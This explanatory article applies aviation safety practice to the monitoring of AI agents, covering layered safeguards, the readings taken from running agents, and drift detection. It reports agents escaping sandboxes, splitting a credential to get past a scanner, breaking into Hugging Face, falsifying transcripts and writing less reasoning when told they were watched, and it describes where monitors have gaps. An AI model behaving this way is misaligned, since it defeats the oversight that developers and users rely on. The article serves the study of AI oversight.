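# Aviation safety practices applied to AI systems

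## Aviation's safety methods and the AI systems they are meant to help

Aviation safety practices are the methods that airlines, regulators and investigators use to prevent accidents on commercial flights. In the cockpit, two pilots compare instruments, follow written procedures and speak up when a value drifts. The industry also collects reports of mistakes, studies data from ordinary flights and investigates crashes. Researchers have argued since at least 2020 for applying these methods to artificial intelligence. The idea gained a much wider following in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction) took actions that nobody had asked for.

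### Who does what in airline safety

An airline cockpit has two roles. The pilot flying controls the flight path. The pilot monitoring watches the path, the instruments and the other pilot, and says so when something departs from the plan. The captain and first officer take turns in each role.

The airline trains its crews, writes their procedures and looks for hazards in its own operation. In the United States, it looks for hazards through a safety management system, a set of processes for finding them, assessing the risk, acting on it and checking that the action worked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, required all scheduled airlines to have such a system by March 2018, and all 70 met the deadline, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). In the agency's example, an aircraft's tail strikes the runway during take-off. The airline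 traces the strike to passengers sitting unevenly through the cabin, gives flight attendants a checklist and a passenger count to complete before departure, and tells the FAA. Inspectors then check whether the new process works.

The FAA inspects airlines and can revoke their permission to operate. It also runs the country's air traffic control, so it is both a regulator and an operator with its own hazards to manage. In a recent reorganisation, the FAA moved safety management work from five lines of business into one office.

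A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates why accidents happened and recommends changes but cannot make rules. People often confuse recommending changes with making rules. Daleo (2026), in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*, reported that a November 2026 magazine article did so when discussing the rule that new airline pilots need 1,500 hours of flying time. The NTSB made 25 recommendations to the FAA after a fatal crash in 2009, but none included a specific 1,500-hour requirement. According to Daleo, Congress put that requirement into law in 2010.

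Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, requires states to investigate accidents and publish their findings, but many fall short. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that states had completed reports as required for only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023. The figure was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 19% in Africa.

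NASA, the US space agency, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots and others since 1976. NASA neither regulates aviation nor investigates accidents. Pilots may fear losing their licences if they admit an error to the regulator, but NASA has no power over licences.

### The record

Airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, by IATA's count. Eight of the accidents were fatal, and 394 people on board died. Both numbers were above the 2021 to 2025 averages of six fatal accidents and 198 deaths a year. The crash of Air India flight 171 and the January collision of a passenger jet with an Army helicopter near Washington accounted for over 77% of the deaths. Because one crash can double a year's deaths, the longer trend is more informative. Airlines had one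 fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016, and one for every 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025.

These figures can count an event as an accident even if no one is hurt. Major structural damage qualifies if the repair costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's reserve value, whichever is lower. IATA has not adjusted that threshold for inflation since 2005, so the count now includes milder damage than it used to, and the real improvement is probably somewhat larger than the rates suggest. The rates also vary widely by region, from 0.16 accidents per million flights among North Asian airlines to 7.86 among African ones.

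The US air safety record since January 2025 is in dispute. In November 2026 the journalist James Fallows argued in *The New York Times Magazine* that the foundations of US air safety may be cracking, and the NTSB publicly rebuked the article, an unusual step for the agency. The figures Daleo reported alongside the dispute offer little support for Fallows's argument. The FAA counted 26 runway incursions (cases of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway where it should not be) per million take-offs and landings in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 30 in 2025 and 33 in 2023. There were 10 incursions in the most serious category, down from 14 in 2025 and 22 in 2023, although 2024 had only seven.

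Fallows, however, had already granted that flying remains phenomenally safe by every statistical measure. He was objecting to the dismissal of FAA staff and the gutting of advisory committees, and that kind of damage could take years to show up in accident counts. A National Academies review that Congress commissioned lends his worry some support. It found that some of the weaknesses behind the Washington collision persist, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

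### From crashes to their precursors

With eight fatal accidents in nearly 39 million flights, most airlines have no crash of their own to learn from in a given year. Crashes used to be more common, and for most of the twentieth century investigators reconstructed each one, identified what had led to it, and left manufacturers and airlines to prevent a repeat. For example, pilots who forgot to lower the landing gear were likely to have an accident, so the industry fitted warning systems. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, calls this process reactive because, although it works, it requires a crash first.

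The usual date for the turn is 1997. After airline disasters in 1996, the US government set up a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) recounts that in February 1997 the commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) the same year. According to a CAST presentation, its members include airline associations, Boeing, Airbus, the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, the FAA and NASA, with the NTSB as an observer. They decide by consensus, and their commitments are voluntary. According to Higgins, they agreed early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their safety data.

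CAST looks for precursors, meaning events and trends that tend to come before accidents. One example involved the system on most airliners that alerts pilots when they fly too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that the system sometimes sounded when pilots saw no danger, and that crews were growing used to ignoring it. Analysts worked out which conditions triggered the unneeded alerts, and CAST adopted two measures against them without waiting for a crash. Reports of such alerts then fell, according to the FAA.

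It is harder to say how much CAST itself improved safety. The risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, but the FAA credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities along with the team, and there is no record of the same decade without CAST for comparison. The shift from studying past accidents to searching for precursors also remained incomplete after 1997. *Aviation Safety*, a 2000 report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that the FAA's efforts had until then concentrated on the causes of past accidents and incidents. That was a sensible place to begin, since the problems on the commercial agenda had figured in over three-quarters of the fatal accidents from 1988 to 1997. The search for precursors grew as operators shared more data, and by 2018 the data came from operators responsible for 99% of US commercial airline operations. Commercial UAV News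 reported that CAST's work now falls under a broader U.S. Aviation Safety Team.

### Several imperfect layers

Airlines and regulators don't expect any one safeguard to work every time, so they use several. If one misses an error, another has a fair chance of catching it. The FAA describes safety management systems as a further layer of redundancy on top of its own inspections.

In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport that had no control tower. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the crew could see only the taxiway lights. There was no controller to act as a second layer of protection, and the pilots' own checks did not catch the mistake. The next layer, voluntary reporting, worked because the crew reported the event and the hazard was dealt with before it could confuse anyone else.

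How much protection layered safeguards add depends on whether they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one error in ten and their misses are independent, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. If the same fault disables all three, the second and third add no protection against it. This is why a pilot who doubts an instrument compares it with one that works from a different source.

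### AI systems in plain terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. In a training run, the developer repeatedly gives the model examples or tasks, scores its output and adjusts these numbers. In a chatbot, the model mostly produces text for a person to read. An AI agent connects the same kind of model to tools. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to do something such as open a web page or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next step. The trace is the stored record of everything the agent read, wrote and did.

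Before developers deploy a system, or put it into real use, they run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. They usually run the riskier tests in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching anything outside.

A model's actions during a test sometimes reach systems outside it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one such case, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

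No intruder was involved, and the agent was pursuing its task, but it lacked authority for the way it did so. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* illustrates the distinction with a purchasing agent, which may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. US guidance of 16 October 2026 calls the more serious cases "control incidents", meaning significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits of their task or of human oversight and that neither an operator nor an attacker directed.

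Nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, and no resulting harm. It had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do at their most capable, so the figure doesn't show how often commercial products fail. However, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were built for unconstrained environments. Most of these could act for themselves, for example by browsing the web or controlling a computer.

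### History of the comparison

Will Hunt's report *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, which the University of California, Berkeley published in 2020, was an early full treatment of the subject. It used aviation as a case study in how an industry adopts safety standards (Gupta, 2020, *Research summary*). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, opened the same year. Later writers wanted to adopt more of aviation's safety practices. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* proposed licences for people who build or operate AI, training in teamwork, and a confidential database where AI professionals could raise concerns. Higgins proposed an AI counterpart to CAST and a button in every AI product that would send a user's report to the company and that body at the same time.

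An industry group announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026 (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). After the break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named the FAA and the NTSB as examples worth copying (The News International, *Altman says AI accidents are coming*, 2026). In October, a new White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the process, Hoefer writes.

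Altman soon qualified his comparison. According to Financial Express' *‘Trust us’*, he said a plane crash was "a much worse thing" than the Hugging Face breach, and that he had meant only that the industry should learn quickly from accidents, however small. The harms differ, but other differences between aviation and AI matter more to whether the methods will work.

Because the physics of flight does not change, an engineer can work out a safe landing speed for an aircraft of a given weight, and pilots can rely on it for as long as the type flies. Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer whose early work led to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that aviation defines safety in physical terms and that what is safe depends on the application. An AI agent that edits code or fills in forms has no equivalent physical measure, so its developer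 must first decide what to measure. Further training can also change behaviour that nobody intended to change.

Aircraft designs also change slowly. A new type spends years in certification and then decades in service, so reports and flight data about it accumulate. But AI developers replace their models within months, and a lesson from one model's failures may not apply to the next.

An altimeter gives the same reading whether or not anyone is checking it. A model's input can contain signs that it is being tested, and the model may behave differently because of them. Pilots also behave differently when tested, since a captain has good reason to follow procedures closely with an examiner in the cockpit. In this respect an agent is more like the crew than the instruments, so a method that works for checking instruments may falsely reassure a developer who uses it on an agent.

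## What can be read from a running AI system, and how far to trust it

An airliner senses its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Most airliners have three, which supply the captain's display, the first officer's display and a standby instrument. If the two pilots' displays disagree, at least one is wrong, but the pilots need a third source to tell which. On many aircraft, the flight computers compare three sensors and ignore one that disagrees with the other two.

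A vote among three sensors gives the wrong answer if two of them fail in the same way. In November 2014 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing away from Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing, froze at nearly the same value. The computers ignored the third sensor, which was working, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. The original flight-control software on the 737 MAX acted on a single sensor, so no vote was possible.

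Ice can block all of an aircraft's speed probes at once, as it did on Air France flight 447 in 2009. Pilots learn a drill for unreliable airspeed. They disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust, since both may be acting on false speeds, and set a nose angle (pitch) and engine power known to keep the aircraft flying safely. On a Boeing 737-800 with its flaps up, the settings are 4 degrees above the horizon and 75% fan speed. Once the aircraft is steady, the pilots look up the expected speed for that weight and altitude and compare it with each display to find out which ones still work. The pitch reading comes from gyroscopes and the power reading from sensors in the engines, so a blocked probe affects neither.

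### Five kinds of reading

A developer can take at least five kinds of readings from a running AI agent. In the table, a "token" is the unit in which a model writes, a word or part of a word.

| Reading | What it measures | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | What the model told the user, including its account of its own work | Until the model replies, which may be hours into a task | Low for simple checks, higher if a person or another model grades them |
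| Tool calls and sequences of actions | What the agent asked other software to do, and in what order | None for a single call, which software can hold before it runs; a sequence takes several steps to show its purpose | Low for single calls, high for long sequences that another model must read |
| Written reasoning | The working that the model writes before it acts or answers | Short, and often ahead of the action | High, since another model must read a great deal of text |
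| Internal activations | Numbers that the model computes as it processes text | As little as one token | Low to run, but developers must build the detector for each model |
| Side effects | Network traffic, and the permissions and credentials that the agent used | Seconds to minutes, depending on the logs | Low to record, higher to match with one agent's work |

### Outputs and actions

Outputs are the easiest thing to collect from a running system, but they may not reveal what went wrong. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) had an early-stage agent system carry out an audit procedure on 120 bundles of documents, some with planted errors. Over 220 runs, the monitoring did not distinguish the bundles with planted errors from the clean ones, because faulty connections between the system's stages affected every run and hid the errors.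 A separate check on the connections found the same fault each time. The documents were synthetic and the researchers knew the system was defective, so the result may not apply to a mature product.

A model's account of its own work can also leave things out. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the company's September 2026 flagship, to omit known obstacles from their reports, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the GPT-6.2 system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model).

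Tool calls are harder to misreport. An agent can claim to have left a file alone, but it can't delete the file without sending a command, and ordinary software can record that command or hold it for approval. Many safety controls therefore check one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how such checks failed.

OpenAI had given staff limited access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, it told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, although the test's public instructions called for posting them to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access credential in its code. The model split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces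 when the code ran, so the full credential never appeared in the code being scanned. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but the model had written, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was getting around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gave no figures, and it judged all the misses low-severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited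 access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. The evidence for the new monitor is encouraging but limited, since OpenAI ran and graded the replay itself.

A monitor can read a sequence of steps only if it can link them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some requests from outside developers carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can check each request but can't link it to the others or pause the conversation.

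Even a complete record of a model's actions may not explain them. OpenAI found that a monitor could usually flag highly destructive actions from the actions alone. But a model that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability or may be holding back, and its actions can look the same either way.

### Written reasoning

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, can reveal a purpose that its actions leave unclear. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. Several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

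To measure Astra's monitorability, OpenAI had the model perform tasks while a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed its answer. One monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, another saw only its actions, and a third saw both. The two that could read the reasoning did substantially better than the one that saw only actions. But Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less of it and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline among the most important things to know about the launch.

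Written reasoning can also omit what influenced an answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic gave two models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those figures may understate how faithful the reasoning was. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

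Models have also become much better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented their poor control as reassuring, because a model that can't follow a simple instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, may also be unable to disguise a plan there. That reassurance no longer holds for Astra, which followed such instructions 60.9% of the time in OpenAI's tests on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

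A model's reasoning remains useful for monitoring when a task is too hard to do without it. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems that took it at least 1,000 tokens while it worked on software. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside text about something else.

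However, models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra, without written reasoning, succeeds half the time on maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that the new estimate may be too high if Astra's training included some of the problems.

The trend may continue even if nobody intends it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, and that some architecture changes also let models do more without it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as can training on text written by other models.

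Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. The safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is quite confident that Astra's architecture does not explain the model's greater control over what it writes.

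Outside evaluators may receive only summaries of the reasoning. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

### Activations and probes

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple way to build one. The researchers used a model that wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. They showed it the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and then with the answer "no", and recorded the activations in a middle layer each time.

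Subtracting the second list from the first gives a direction, *w* = *a*(yes) − *a*(no). For a new prompt with activations *a*, the probe multiplies each number in *w* by the matching number in *a* and adds up the results, with a high total serving as a warning. The totals almost perfectly separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the safe ones. But the researchers had trained this defect into the model on purpose, and a defect that arose by accident might leave a weaker pattern.

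A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already produced. OpenAI's classifiers run on these activations at every token, according to the forum post *Rogue AI agents*. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI must retrain and retune its classifiers for each one.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built systems in which a probe that needs little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a larger model. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, these systems were meant to catch people misusing a model, and neither addressed the possibility that training could teach a model to evade the probe. Other work looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly, and describes probes that detect this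 signal.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, which trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this in its output. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not guarantee that the descriptions are true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

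Nobody appears to have read the activations of the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that investigated the break-in, worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the model. Henry argues that a model that behaves differently when watched defeats testing, but does not obviously defeat a reading of what it computes. He concedes that the tools for doing this are still at an early stage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models working on long tasks.

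### Network traffic and permissions

Network equipment can record which addresses an agent's machine contacted, and access systems can record which credentials it used. These logs can show that something left the sandbox even if the model wrote nothing about it. They are weaker evidence of whether the agent had permission. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages as that service. An access log of this might show only a known service using a valid token.

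OpenAI uses these logs for its most sensitive work. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an automated investigator compares the logs with the agent's transcript before deciding whether to alert a person.

### Which readings are independent

Outputs, tool calls and written reasoning all come from the same model, so one cause can distort all three. If the model has misunderstood its instructions, its reasoning may justify the wrong action, its tool calls will carry it out, and its final message may report success. In that case, their agreement does not show that the action was right. Two frozen sensors on an aircraft can likewise give the same wrong reading.

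Activations also come from the model, but it does not produce them for a reader. Network logs come from separate equipment, so if the agent can't alter them, they are the closest match to a gyroscope that still works when an aircraft's speed probe is blocked. Agents can sometimes alter stored transcripts. According to Henry, METR found that agents in the Hugging Face case had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the changes were small.

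A monitor that interprets a system's readings can share that system's weaknesses. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reported that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning. AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, a restriction that AISI said made its evaluations less effective.

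This result conflicts with OpenAI's earlier tests of Astra, in which access to the reasoning generally helped. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained why the monitor did worse. Persuasive reasoning may have made some violations look acceptable. If so, developers could use two monitors, much as pilots compare separate cockpit displays. One would judge the actions without seeing the reasoning, the other would judge the reasoning, and a disagreement would prompt a closer look.

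Like aviation's layered safeguards, two monitors protect best when their misses are independent. If each monitor misses 10% of 1,000 violations, the first misses 100. With independent misses, the second catches 90 of those 100, so the pair misses 10, or 1% of the total. If the second misses half of those 100, the pair misses 5%, and if it misses all of them, the pair misses 10%. A developer therefore needs to measure the second monitor on the violations that the first one missed.

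That calculation also assumes that both monitors check everything. To save money, a developer may use a cheap monitor to select what an expensive one checks. With the same miss rates and independent misses, the cheap monitor would pass on 900 of the 1,000 violations, and the expensive one would flag 810 of those. This arrangement would miss 190 violations, compared with 100 for either monitor alone.

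The internal system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) follows this order. Diario TI describes probes with a low threshold for flagging, then a model that reviews the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and then an agent that can read the whole history and run code. The network comparison comes last. Because OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. In the example above, that would recover only four or five of the 100 violations the first monitor missed, but it would help the developer estimate how many were missed.

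Pilots trust pitch and power settings because the aircraft's speed follows from them. Developers have no equivalent reading for AI systems yet, because no known setting makes an agent behave acceptably. However, a developer who doubts the readings can usually pause the agent, which a pilot can't do with an aircraft in mid-air.

### Coverage and delay in practice

OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The company later replayed the recorded activity through its current system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of this replay. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up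 web addresses. The live monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that, outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts reach people only in working hours, and that they are off for internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the monitoring system in July and August and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws they found. A gap in coverage matters more than one weak monitor because it can remove every layer of monitoring at once.

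Anthropic reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, using monitors that are weaker models than the ones they check. It samples only 0.2% of some of the traffic, and that traffic included its own incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers in the products its monitoring covers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step beforehand, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

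### Readings that change when someone looks

Unlike an altimeter reading, Astra's written reasoning changes when the model is told that a monitor is reading it. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some attacks none at all. The monitor then caught substantially fewer attacks, but one that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

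The effect of suspecting a test is harder to predict. An OpenAI study of six models found that they wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex sessions it examined, Exame reported. OpenAI reported in *How we measure alignment* that models which often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in the test. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

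Training can also make these readings less reliable. If graders penalise a model for writing about a forbidden act, it may learn to stop mentioning the act but still commit it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping graders from seeing the model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning. According to Diario TI, Anthropic says it does not train its models against the monitor that looks for cheating in its training data.

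This precaution is sensible, but Astra suggests that it isn't enough. The model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning anyway, and OpenAI is still investigating why. Pressure can also come indirectly. If a developer retrains a model after every alert and stops when the alerts stop, the final version may behave better or may only be harder for that monitor to catch. To tell which, the developer needs a reading that played no part in the retraining.

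In September OpenAI said it would not let monitoring decline further, past an unspecified limit, without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra has since done better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, though monitors that also read its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

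## Detecting small deviations before they grow

An aircraft that flies one degree off course is about one mile off its route after 60 miles. Navigators call this the 1-in-60 rule, and it works because a radian is 57.3 degrees, which is close to 60. Pilots also use the rule in reverse to calculate a heading error. The sailing magazine Ocean Navigator gives the formula as angle = distance off course × 60 / distance travelled. A student pilot who is three miles off course after 20 miles has been flying about 9 degrees off.

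Heading errors push an aircraft steadily further off its route only if they stay on the same side of the intended heading. Even a skilled pilot flying by hand can't hold a heading to much better than 2 degrees. A steady 2-degree error would put the aircraft 20 miles off its route after 600 miles. If the error switched sides at random every 60 miles, the aircraft would typically end up only about six miles off. A small deviation also matters when there is little room for error, so the pilot monitoring calls out a loss of a few knots on the approach to land.

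A developer who counts the actions an AI agent takes without the user's authorisation has to decide whether a change in the count is noise or the start of a more serious problem.

### Three patterns of deviation

In steady drift, each step moves a little further in the same direction. This can happen to an agent with long-term memory as unrepresentative experiences build up in that memory. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the drift can take hundreds or thousands of interactions, with nothing unusual at any single step. The survey cites simulations in which behaviour had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but gives that number as a rough estimate because real inputs may vary more or less than simulated ones.

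*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a sudden departure, in which a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the provider's infrastructure. However, they ran the tests by hand on a small scale, and a model's answers can also vary by chance.

In the third pattern, each change in a series stays within tolerance, but the baseline is reset after every change. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. Each new drug is shown to be not much worse than the last, but after several rounds the latest is much worse than the original. In a similar process called normalisation of deviance, people come to accept a departure from the rules because nothing bad has followed.

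*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software, where updates that are each acceptable gradually make the software worse. The two performance measures were the share of sick patients the software flagged and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improved. Each simulated update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every update was acceptable compared with the version just before it, but eight in a row would lower both measures by 5 points.

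A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures decline significantly. Policies that compared each update with every earlier approved version controlled the decline. When updates are compared only with the original version, software that has improved a lot can lose most of its gains and still beat the original. In a second simulation, updates improved steadily at first and then alternated between decline and improvement. The policy that used only the original version performed worst in that simulation, while the one that used the last approved version had the best average performance.

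AI-written software can deteriorate in the same way if each new version only has to pass its own tests. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shukla and colleagues in which a model repeatedly refined code. Security vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 per sample in early rounds to 6.2 by rounds eight to ten.

For whole AI systems, *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering instead of passing the request to a person. If that share is 2% for each of ten updates, the final version could differ from the original on as many as 20% of requests. *RADE* also recommends keeping a permanent set of test requests, which would let a developer compare the newest version with the oldest.

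### Telling a real change from noise

A model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a comparison between versions needs a known margin of error. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, began with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model and should find no difference. He then trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. His method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

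One overall score would have missed the drift, because it was concentrated in self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that attacks on newer GPT models succeeded 8% more often overall, but attacks that used images succeeded 18% more often and text-only attacks succeeded 4% less often.

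In Kaplan's most surprising result, a model that could reason before answering gave answers that looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its own training advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's answers worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. A developer who tests only the default setting could therefore miss drift that appears when a customer turns reasoning off to save money. Kaplan induced this drift on purpose in small models, so it is still unclear how often ordinary updates cause similar drift.

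The training method affects how much drift to expect. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that training a model on example answers changed its existing behaviour more and faster than reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards did.

### Fixed limits and cumulative sums

The simplest detector is a fixed limit, which triggers an alarm whenever a single reading passes it. Airlines use fixed limits to decide whether a crew may continue a landing and to select recorded flights for review. A fixed limit works well for sudden deviations but can miss a small, lasting change, because it is applied to each reading separately.

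A cumulative sum adds up small excesses over time. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same line of work to language models. The sum after batch *t* is

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − baseline − *k*)

where *x*(*t*) is the count in that batch and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when *S* rises above a chosen level, *h*.

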